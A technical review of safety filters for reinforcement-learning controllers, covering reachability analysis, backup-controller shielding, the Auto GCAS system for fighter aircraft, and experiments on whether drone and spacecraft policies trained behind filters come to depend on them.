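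For a drone flying straight at a wide wall, the simplest escape is to brake. If $v$ is its speed, $b$ its maximum deceleration and $\tau$ the delay before a command takes effect, the stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 7.5 m/s, with 8 m/s² of braking and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drone needs $0.75+3.52\approx4.3$ m to stop. A command is safe only if the drone will still have enough room to stop after carrying it out. A filter whose model left out the delay would command braking 3.5 m from the wall, and the drone would hit it at about 3.5 m/s.

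### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses the same kind of game as a worst-case shield, but with continuous motion instead of grid cells. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial, give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One player steers the first aircraft, and the opponent steers the second. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the opponent can force a loss of separation at some time within a chosen horizon, whatever the first aircraft does. (A backward reachable set counts only violations at the end of the horizon, so it could miss two aircraft that pass too close and then separate.)

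For a single drone, the opponent controls the wind and any errors in the model, within limits set by the designer. The opponent can respond instantly to each command but can't foresee later ones.

It matters whether the controller or the disturbance moves first. Suppose a drone hovers between two walls in a steady wind from an unknown side. For every wind there is a tilt that holds the drone in place, but no sequence of tilts fixed in advance works against every wind. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, the work on cars, mixes up the two cases. It defines a doomed state as one where a single disturbance causes failure under every control, and a safe state as one where a single control prevents failure under every disturbance. It calls these sets complements, but the hovering drone belongs to neither.

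### The value function and its filter

Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a violation. The value function $V(x)$ is the lowest margin that will occur from now on if both players choose as well as possible:

$$V(x)=\inf_{\text{disturbance}}\ \sup_{\text{control}}\ \inf_{t\ge0}\ \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

Here inf and sup mean the lowest and highest achievable values, and the disturbance responds to the control as described above.

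In the wall example, a disturbance of up to $w$ can weaken the braking to $b-w$. At a distance $d$ from the wall, ignoring the delay, the value is

$$V=d-\frac{v^2}{2(b-w)}$$

With $d=5$ m and $v=7.5$ m/s, $V$ is 1.5 m in calm air and 0.7 m with a disturbance of 1.5 m/s². With a disturbance of 3 m/s², $V$ is $-0.6$ m, so the drone is no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

The states with $V\ge0$ form the largest control-invariant set inside the safe set. Barrier functions usually protect a smaller set, because the designer has to guess a formula for it. Here a program finds the set by solving an equation, which Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write as

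$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_d\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x)$$

where $u$ is the command, $d$ is now the disturbance and $f$ gives the resulting rate of change of the state. The first term ensures that the value never exceeds the present margin. The second describes how the value changes under the best command and the worst disturbance. The program starts at the end of the horizon, where the value equals the margin, and works backwards in time. With a long enough horizon, the values inside the safe region stop changing.

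The same value function supplies the filter:

$$\kappa(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the policy's command} & \text{if } V(x)>0\\[2pt] \displaystyle\arg\max_u\min_d\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,f(x,u,d) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy can issue any command while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter applies the command that raises it fastest under the worst disturbance. In the wall example, the drone keeps its speed until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as it can, whereas a barrier filter slows it down gradually. A computer checks $V$ only at intervals, so the filter has to act slightly before $V$ reaches zero. At 50 checks a second, a drone moving at 7.5 m/s travels 15 cm between checks.

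### A quadrotor that learned above a hard floor

Fisac and colleagues tested this filter on real quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height indoors. Their model had only two state variables, altitude $x_1$ and vertical speed $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=k_Tu+k_0+g+d(x)$$

Here $u$ is the thrust command (between 0 and 1), $g$ is $-9.8$ m/s², $k_T$ and $k_0$ are constants measured on the ground, and $d(x)$ covers everything the model leaves out. A separate controller held the drone level, a motion-capture system measured its position, and the safe set was all heights between the floor and the 2.8 m ceiling.

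In the first experiment, the policy started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. It applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the drone just above it. The policy kept failing and the filter kept taking over until about 40 seconds into the flight, when the policy got the drone to climb. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor. The drone never crashed.

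A fixed limit on the disturbance may be too cautious or too optimistic, so the second experiment estimated the limit from flight data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity and how uncertain that prediction is. The first estimate, from 10 seconds of data, gave a safe set that was too large. The drone soon measured forces close to the edge of the predicted range, and the filter stopped it from descending. This restriction lasted until a second estimate, from 20 seconds of data, gave a more accurate set.

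The third experiment showed why this check on the model matters. A fan on the floor blew at the drone from the side, and the model did not include this airflow. Without the check, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, even though the filter was running and allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². With the check, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the affected area. Fisac and colleagues show one flight for each version, so the results show that the failure can occur and that the check can prevent it, but not how often either happens.

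They also prove that the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. Suppose $V$ is 0.5 m now, and the disturbance stays within its limits in every state where $V$ is exactly 0.2 m. The safe controller can then keep $V$ from falling below 0.2 m even if the limits are wrong elsewhere, because the drone would have to pass through one of those states first. Checking all of those states in flight takes a lot of computation, so the experiments checked only the drone's current state. That gives a weaker guarantee, since the model may fail in the next state. The Gaussian process gives 95% confidence for each state separately, so the chance that its limits hold throughout a flight may be much lower.

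### Why grids fail beyond a few dimensions

The usual solver stores $V$ on a grid of states. Like a shield's table, the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fisac and colleagues needed about two seconds to update their two-variable model. If each additional variable multiplied the work by 100, four variables would take five and a half hours and six would take more than six years. Six variables describe position and velocity in three dimensions but leave out the drone's tilt.

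Bansal and colleagues describe ways to reduce the computation. One splits the model into smaller parts and solves each separately. Another computes the value at a single state in real time, but only if the equations of motion are linear, which a quadrotor's are not.

Splitting the model can also hide a danger. Fisac and colleagues could use two variables because vertical motion was nearly independent of the rest. The fan weakened that independence by pushing the drone sideways. The other controllers used more of the motors' power to compensate, which disturbed the vertical motion that the filter was protecting.

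### Learning the value function

A neural network can replace the grid. In discrete time and without a disturbance, *CrossSafe* (2026), which concerns safety filters for different robot bodies, gives the equation for the value function as

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The lowest margin from now on is either the present one or the lowest margin after the best next action, whichever is smaller.

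This equation resembles the ones that reinforcement learning solves, but it has false solutions. For example, if the lowest margin in any state is $-1$ m, setting $V=-5$ in every state also satisfies the equation, so a program that started with those values would never correct them.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version to remove this problem:

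$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the flight continues after each step. Each round of updates now multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the equation has only one solution. If the program starts from values of $-5$ with $\gamma=0.99$, the value of a state with a 2 m margin rises to $-4.93$ in the first round and keeps improving.

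The 2019 team checked its Q-learning results against exact and numerical solutions. It also learned safe sets and safe policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. That is far more than is practical on a grid, and more than the 12 needed to describe a rigid quadrotor.

### What the learned version no longer proves

Discounting makes the value easier to learn but also changes it. The discounted value is a weighted average of the lowest margins over shorter and longer flights, so it is never lower than the true value and can label a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable.

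Suppose a drone is 3.2 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² with no delay. It needs 3.52 m to stop, so the true value is $-0.32$ m. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 50 steps a second, the discounted value is $+0.19$ m, and the filter would let the drone continue. With $\gamma=0.999$, the value is $-0.26$ m, which has the right sign, but each round is guaranteed to remove only 0.1% of the error.

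*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also criticizes earlier discounted methods, some of which changed the meaning of the value function. It proposes an equation that preserves the boundary where the value is zero, and reports close agreement with conventional solutions in numerical tests. This would remove the error due to discounting, but a neural network still has to solve the equation.

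Like the learned cost estimates in ProSh, the network can be wrong in states it has rarely seen. These errors matter most near the boundary, where a small error can change the sign of $V$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says that guaranteeing safety during a limited amount of training is difficult because learning a good value function takes many samples and networks can forget what they learned earlier.

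Wind makes the problem harder. According to the survey, some methods must learn an extra model or a policy for the disturbance. If that policy misses the worst gust, the value function will be too high. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a disturbance player in its discounted equation, but it also averages over random outcomes. Suppose a command has a 99% chance of leading to a value of 0.5 m and a 1% chance of leading to $-1$ m. The average is 0.485 m, so the command appears safe even though one flight in 100 would end in a violation.

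In the work on cars, the function is learned from recorded extreme driving and used as a cost in a CMDP rather than as a filter. An inaccurate value makes training less effective but doesn't break a guarantee, because the CMDP doesn't guarantee safety at every step.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) recovers a guarantee by treating the learned policy as an untrusted source of suggestions and supervising it in operation. If a program can check that the proposed escape works from the aircraft's current state, it doesn't have to prove that the network is right in every state.

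### Simulating the escape before each command

The backup-controller method makes this check for every command. At each control step, the onboard computer does the following:

1. It simulates the policy's command for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. It checks that the whole simulated path avoids obstacles and ends in a state where the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely.
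4. If the path passes, it sends the policy's command. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

Suppose the drone from the opening example is 4.5 m from the wall, its computer checks commands 50 times a second, and the backup manoeuvre is full braking. The drone will travel 0.75 m before a new command takes effect. If the policy's next command is to hold speed for one step, the drone will travel another 0.15 m and then need 3.52 m to stop, a total of 4.42 m, so the computer accepts the command. If the command is instead to accelerate towards the wall at 8 m/s² for that step, the total is 4.57 m, and the computer rejects it.

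After holding its speed for one step, the drone is 4.35 m from the wall. Holding speed again would still require 4.42 m, so the computer starts the backup manoeuvre, and the drone stops with 8 cm to spare.

The safety proof follows the same pattern. The aircraft starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre works, and each command that passes the check leaves it in another state where this is true. If a command fails the check, the aircraft can still fly the manoeuvre that passed the previous one. The proof holds for any policy, including an untrained one, but only if the simulation matches the aircraft.

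A drone can end its escape by hovering, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its escape can end in a circle it can keep flying without hitting anything. At 20 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, the circle has a radius of about 41 m, and the aeroplane needs more space to roll into the turn.

The method usually protects a smaller set of states than Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does, because it considers only the escapes the designer has provided. Suppose the drone is 4 m from the centre of a thin pole. It can't stop in that distance, but with 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration it will be 0.75 m to one side by the time it reaches the pole. A braking backup would reject this state, although the drone could safely swerve. The designer can add left, right and upward manoeuvres, but each command then requires more simulations.

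The length of the simulation also limits the drone's speed. If the simulation covers only half a second after the policy's command and must end in a hover, a drone that brakes at 8 m/s² can't exceed about 4 m/s, even in an empty field. Braking from 7.5 m/s takes 0.94 seconds, so flying at that speed requires a longer simulation.

### From Simplex to model predictive shielding

This division of labour predates its use with learned policies. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. Separate decision logic lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one can still recover the system. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller works and that the switch happens in time, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller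 is safe.

Model predictive shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It uses the simulation described above to decide when to switch, instead of a fixed boundary computed in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports that the original version combines a recovery strategy with a linear controller that stabilises the system. It assumes a known model with no randomness.

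A later version, statistical model predictive shielding, handles randomness by simulating many escapes with a known random model. The number of simulations grows quickly as the permitted risk falls. If a flight has 1,000 steps and the operator accepts a total risk of 5%, sharing that risk equally gives each step a limit of 0.005%. To show with 95% confidence that one command meets this limit, the computer would need to simulate about 60,000 escapes without a failure, or three million a second at 50 commands a second.

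### Recovery with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli replace the known model with Gaussian processes that learn how the system moves. For each command, the program predicts a range of possible states at every step of the recovery. It accepts the command if, with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$, the predicted path stays in the safe set and reaches a known control-invariant set within $N$ steps. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

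The program adds up the risks with the union bound:

$$\mathbb P[\text{the system stays safe for } T \text{ steps}]\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t$$

The calculation needs no random samples, because a Gaussian process describes its uncertainty with a formula. For a single variable at a single moment, the program covers 95% of outcomes by allowing 1.96 standard deviations on each side. To reduce the risk of an outcome outside the range to 0.00005, it allows 4.06. This makes the range about twice as wide but takes no extra computing time. The smaller risk figure holds only if the true errors follow the bell curve that far from the centre, and a short training flight contains almost no errors that large.

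The theorem also assumes that the designer already has a linear backup controller and a set in which it keeps the system safe under every permitted disturbance and sensor error. Finding that set requires a model near the hover point, even though the method treats the full dynamics as unknown. The sensor errors follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so in principle one could be large enough to make the backup controller fail. The guarantee therefore applies only once the learned model is accurate enough and while sensor errors stay within reasonable limits.

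Goodall and Belardinelli report that their method learned well on continuous control tasks without violating the constraints. One task was balancing a pole on a cart, a system with far fewer state variables than a quadrotor.

### Learning the backup manoeuvre

A better backup controller lets the policy use more of the safe set. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) therefore learn the backup manoeuvre. They train a network to bring the system quickly and safely into a small base set $\mathcal B$ around an equilibrium such as hovering, where a simple linear controller is provably safe.

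Let $x_b(t)$ be the simulated state after the backup controller has flown for $t$ seconds. The margin of the present state is

$$h(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le T}h_{\mathcal S}\big(x_b(t)\big),\ \ h_{\mathcal B}\big(x_b(T)\big)\Big\}$$

where $h_{\mathcal S}$ is positive inside the safe set and $h_{\mathcal B}$ is positive inside the base set. If $h(x)$ is positive, the backup manoeuvre stays safe and ends in the base set. The network needs no separate proof, because a poor manoeuvre only makes the protected set smaller.

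Yun and colleagues use $h$ as a barrier function and change the policy's command just enough to satisfy the resulting conditions, which is less abrupt than switching controllers. The backup command always satisfies these conditions and respects the motors' limits, so a safe command exists whenever the state is inside the protected set. The barrier filter in the earlier braking example lacked this guarantee.

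The team reports 100% safety and better performance than every alternative on two tasks. One was an aerobatic loop by a quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a conventional grid. The proof assumes exactly known equations of motion and no disturbance. It also covers every instant of the simulated escape, but the program checks only a finite number of points. The perfect score under these conditions supports the method but doesn't show how it would perform in wind or with an inaccurate model.

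### The ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses a backup controller to stop fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. It protects against pilots' mistakes and loss of consciousness, which can happen when hard turns drain blood from the brain. The system contains no learned component. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA.

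The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. According to the Taiwanese report *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026), it warns the pilot when it predicts a collision, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, turns the aircraft and pulls it up. NOWnews describes the system as using artificial intelligence, but comparing a path with a map doesn't require learning. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog, a trade news site.

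The trigger has to leave enough height for the whole manoeuvre. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, takes one second to roll upright, and then pulls up at 5 g. It loses 125 m during the roll and about 210 m during the pull-up. The system therefore has to act by about 340 m to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, but acting much higher would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

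*AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that the laboratory credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft. Defence Blog reproduced Lockheed Martin's May 2020 count of 10 pilots and 9 F-16s saved, and reported that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carried the system at the time. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

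This is strong evidence that a backup controller can prevent real crashes, but the task is unusually favourable. The ground doesn't move, engineers have mapped it in advance, and they know the aircraft's dynamics well. Pilots also need rescuing very rarely, whereas a learned policy that flies fast among obstacles may trigger its filter many times per flight, as the Zhejiang policy did in simulation. If a backup manoeuvre failed once in 1,000 uses, 12 rescues would have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. At that rate, a policy that needed 100 rescues per flight would crash on almost one flight in ten.

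The backup also depends on other aircraft systems. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that the system can't act if the mission computer fails, because it uses that computer's data. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers have had to develop a partly digital version before installing the system. Taiwan's defence minister expects the work to finish by the end of 2027.

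Castrejon also describes two aircraft that do test new autonomous controllers, a Calspan Learjet and the X-62A VISTA. Onboard software restricts the algorithm to a flight envelope smaller than the one the aircraft can handle. If the algorithm leaves that envelope, a human pilot takes over and recovers the aircraft.

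## Training with or without the safety filter

A filter that corrects commands in flight can also run during training, where it changes the experience from which the policy learns. Suppose a drone near a wall takes velocity commands, and its filter lets it approach at no more than 1 m/s. The policy proposes 3 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s, and the drone earns a reward for the resulting movement. The designer has four options:

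- Train without the filter and add it afterwards. During training the drone really flies at 3 m/s, and the policy learns from whatever follows, including crashes.
- Train behind the filter and record the proposal. The learner then sees "3 m/s" paired with the result of flying at 1 m/s.
- Train behind the filter, record the proposal, and subtract a penalty for each correction.
- Train behind the filter and record the corrected action, so that the learner sees "1 m/s" paired with its own result.

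### How each option changes the learning signal

A policy trained without the filter has not been exposed to its corrections. In flight, the policy may repeatedly push against the limit and be stopped by the filter. Engineers call the resulting rapid switching of commands chattering.

Training with the filter in place removes this mismatch, because the policy learns on the combined system that will fly. But every proposal above 1 m/s now has the same result, so the outcome doesn't distinguish 3 m/s from 10 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways of learning despite it. One treats the filter as an unknown part of the environment, so the value estimate must learn the filter's effect from experience. The other computes gradients through the filter. In the wall example, a proposal $u$ reaches the drone as $\min(u,1)$,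 which has zero slope for every $u$ above 1, so these gradients don't push the policy to lower an excessive proposal.

A penalty on corrections restores the difference. With a penalty of $\alpha(u-1)^2$ and $\alpha=1$, the policy loses 4 points for proposing 3 m/s and 81 for proposing 10 m/s. It also gets this signal without crashing. A constant penalty per correction is the same for both proposals, so the policy improves only when one of its random variations falls below 1 m/s.

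Recording the corrected action is the practice that Koenighofer and colleagues recommended for shields. It can work with SAC, which learns from stored data whatever controller produced it, although the learner then never sees what an unsafe proposal leads to. It doesn't suit PPO, which assumes that the recorded actions came from the current policy. If the policy draws its commands from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the basic update moves $\mu$ in proportion to

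$$A\,\frac{u_{\text{rec}}-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $u_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded command and $A$ measures how much better than expected the outcome was. Normally the recorded commands fall evenly on both sides of $\mu$. If $\mu=3$ and the program always records 1, a good outcome pulls $\mu$ towards 1, but a bad outcome pushes it the other way, towards faster flight at the wall.

### 880 agents, tested with the filter on and off

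*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compared these options by training 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. The tasks, none of which involved an aircraft, were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer.

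The five training methods were no filter, no filter with a penalty for violations, a filter alone, a filter with a constant penalty for interventions, and a filter with the corrected action recorded. Each of the four filters either used a safe set computed in advance or simulated a backup manoeuvre, and either switched to the backup controller at the last moment or made the smallest correction that satisfied a barrier condition. The team tested each finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

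The table gives the percentage of successful dockings for agents trained using PPO with a safety filter. The first number in each cell was measured with the filter on and the second with it off.

| Filter | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed set, switching | 85 / 83 | 88 / 89 | 60 / 55 | 94 / 93 |
| Precomputed set, barrier | 96 / 23 | 93 / 80 | 68 / 54 | 89 / 89 |
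| Simulated backup, switching | 92 / 34 | 73 / 46 | 50 / 44 | 89 / 92 |
| Simulated backup, barrier | 96 / 19 | 95 / 77 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

In two dimensions, agents trained with three of the four filters docked almost every time with the filter on and failed most of the time with it off. The penalty reduced this dependence but didn't always remove it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on the filter, that the random seed influences which ones do, and that training with a filter always carries this risk.

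The docking rate alone understates the problem. Agents trained behind the precomputed switching filter without a penalty still docked 83% of the time after the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty broke a speed limit on about 1 step in 565.

Hamilton and colleagues found this filter, which they call explicit simplex, the best for learning. They suggest that a filter that waits until the last moment lets the agent gather more varied experience than one that steers it away early. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The simulated-backup barrier filter in three dimensions intervened on every step, and when the team switched it on for agents that had trained without any filter, their success fell from 80% to 3%. Its poor score therefore probably reflects a fault in that filter or its settings.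 The explicit simplex filter evidently let the spacecraft exceed its speed limit. With it switched on, the unpenalised agents in two dimensions averaged a return of −22.5, and under the published reward only repeated speeding penalties could bring the return that low.

Chance also strongly affects the success rates. The team trained four groups of ten agents on the two-dimensional task with a violation penalty and no filter. The groups should have performed alike when tested without a filter, but their success rates ranged from 68% to 93%. Differences of ten or twenty points between filters may therefore be due to chance. The fall from 92% to 34% is more reliable because both rates come from the same agents, tested with the filter on and off.

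Recording the corrected action did not work with PPO, as expected from its update formula. PPO agents trained this way docked on at most 3% of runs, and on the pendulum task they lasted only 65 of 200 steps without the filter. SAC agents trained the same way balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps. SAC almost never learned to dock under any method, partly because the reward was designed for PPO, so the docking results provide little evidence about whether SAC agents come to depend on the filter.

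The best method overall was to train agents without a filter, using an ordinary penalty for violations. These agents were consistently among the best performers when tested without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the filter with an intervention penalty only where training itself must be safe, and they consider a well-designed reward more important than safe exploration.

They also explain why earlier papers had reported larger benefits. When they tried to reproduce some of those results from the original code, they found three kinds of unfair comparison. Some papers gave easier starting conditions only to the agents with the safety method. Some made the ordinary agents continue after a crash, which forced them to learn a second, impossible task. Some tuned the settings of the safety method but left the competing method at its defaults. After they corrected for these differences,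 almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Learning to fly a figure of eight behind a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied this question on a simulated drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. A PPO policy controlled the four rotors of a Crazyflie to follow a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have violated them. At every step, the filter searched for a safe sequence of commands over the next 0.4 seconds. The team combined three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising each correction by its squared size times a weight $\alpha$, and starting every flight from a state that the filter could keep safe.

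The table compares this combination with ordinary training. The return has a maximum of 250 and excludes penalties. Command roughness was measured with the filter on.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Roughness | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
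| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding a filter to a policy trained without one lowered its performance and produced the roughest commands. Training behind the filter with $\alpha=1$ gave the highest return, but a well-chosen violation penalty came within four points, and results within each group varied by about 14 points. The filter's clear advantage was safer training, with violations falling from at least 67% of steps to about 0.2%. Violations didn't reach zero because the team let the filter exceed its limits slightly when there was no other solution.

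The last four rows also show the effect of the penalty's size, which Hamilton and colleagues left for future work. With a weak penalty, the policy was almost useless without its filter. At $\alpha=10$, its average return was the same with or without the filter, but about 3 points lower than at $\alpha=1$. The filter was still necessary, because every policy broke some limits when the team removed it.

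Training with the filter also needed less experience. With all three changes and $\alpha=1$, the policy reached 80% of its final return in about a tenth of the steps that ordinary training without a penalty needed, and it passed a return of 200 in 40% as many. However, each step took about five times as long to compute, so passing 200 took roughly twice as much computing time. The saving in steps matters most for a drone that trains in real flight, where experience is scarcer than computing time.

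Some of the benefit came from the starting states. Only the filtered agents began every training flight from a state known to be recoverable, which is the first unfair comparison that Hamilton and colleagues describe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this change alone improved both learning speed and final return. A designer could therefore gain part of the advantage by using the filter only to choose starting states.

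*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a drifting car. Training converged faster with the filter, and the filter made fewer corrections as the policy improved. Early episodes still ended prematurely because the car accumulated large sideways errors, even though the filter corrected it heavily.

### The Crazyflie flights

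In the real flights, the policy commanded only roll and pitch, and each version flew the figure of eight five times. The filtered policy with $\alpha=1$ scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for a policy trained with a violation penalty and 264 for one trained with no filter or penalty.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues summarise the filtered policies as earning up to 1.5% more return than the penalised policy, with commands 7% rougher. These figures come from two different filtered policies. The policy with the higher return had commands 39% rougher than the penalised policy's. The policy with commands only 7% rougher used $\alpha=10$ and scored 306, less than the penalised policy. On the real drone, training with the filter was much better than ignoring safety until deployment, but not clearly better than training with an ordinary penalty.

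The guarantee for the filter used in the flights also covers only model errors of up to 0.0515. The team had measured an error as large as 0.1267, but it treated the largest errors as outliers when it designed the filter, so the proof doesn't hold when they occur.

### A theorem about the best achievable performance

These experiments leave open whether a filter limits what a policy can eventually achieve. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't. Let $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of all actions in state $s$ that are certain to keep the system in the largest control-invariant set. A perfect filter $\phi$ always returns an action from $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and never changes an action already in that set.

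The proof compares two problems. In one, the policy proposes anything and the filter corrects it. In the other, the policy may choose only safe actions. Their best values satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}V(s)&=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}\\&=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}\end{aligned}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The two lines are equal because the filter can output every safe action and nothing else. With $\gamma$ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so both problems have the same best value. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return is therefore, when it flies with the same filter, within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can earn.

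The theorem assumes that the control-invariant set is not empty, which requires an upper limit on gusts, and that every training flight starts inside the set. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these assumptions, learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with the filter in place, provided they still explore enough.

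The strongest assumption is that the filter is perfect, meaning that it permits every safe action. Oh and colleagues describe their result as covering a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but their proof requires a perfect one. If a drone could safely approach a wall at 1 m/s but its filter allows only 0.5 m/s, training can't make it approach faster. The same argument then shows only that the policy can do as well as any policy restricted to 0.5 m/s. Barrier filters and backup controllers usually protect a smaller set of states than the largest that could be kept safe, so for them the theorem describes an ideal to approach.

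### The car experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle fast inside a wall. SAC trained with a filter that simulated a learned backup manoeuvre ending in a stop had no violations in five training runs per task. Its final return matched or exceeded that of CPO and of ordinary SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. A second filter, based on a learned value function, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or ordinary SAC.

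An appendix to the longer version, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), makes this comparison look less even. The backup policy and value function behind the filters trained for two million steps, while the violation counts cover only the 100,000 or 150,000 steps of task training that followed. The team also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best results, but ran CPO as released. CPO's networks had layers of 64 units and the other methods' had layers of 256, although the main text says that all methods had networks of equal capacity. None of this affects the theorem, but the violation count of zero leaves out the filter's own training, which is worthwhile only if a designer does it in simulation or reuses the filter for many tasks.

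### Whether the theorem answers the dependence finding

The theorem applies to a policy that keeps its filter, so it can hold even if the policy performs badly without the filter. It also helps explain why a policy comes to depend on its filter. With a perfect filter, proposing 10 m/s toward the wall yields the same reward as proposing the 1 m/s that the filter would substitute, so both can be optimal and the reward does not favor the safe proposal. The policy with $\alpha=1$ on the simulated Crazyflie fits this explanation, since it had the highest return with its filter and a very low return without it.

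Recent work accepts this and treats the two components as inseparable. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive tasks, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains its policy with PPO behind a learned filter and adds no safety term to the reward, so that the policy doesn't face conflicting safety and performance objectives. Its filter keeps learning alongside the policy, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumption of a fixed filter.

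Always running a policy with its filter is reasonable as long as the filter always works. But a drone's filter can fail to find a solution, receive a wrong position, or stop because its computer fails. If the software then sends the unfiltered command, as it did with the rival filters tested by AL-Sunni and colleagues, a policy that has learned to depend on the filter is the worst source of that command. The Crazyflie results suggest that penalizing corrections during training reduces this risk with little downside, although a trusted backup controller would be a better fallback than a policy trained with or without the penalty.

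### Learning only among safe controllers

A designer can avoid the choice by making every available action safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated 1.5 kg quadcopter that has to move to a hover point. The policy chooses from a finite list of gain settings for a conventional controller, rather than commanding thrust or torque. Each setting is supposed to keep the drone in a safe set, so even a random policy would be safe and training would need no filter.

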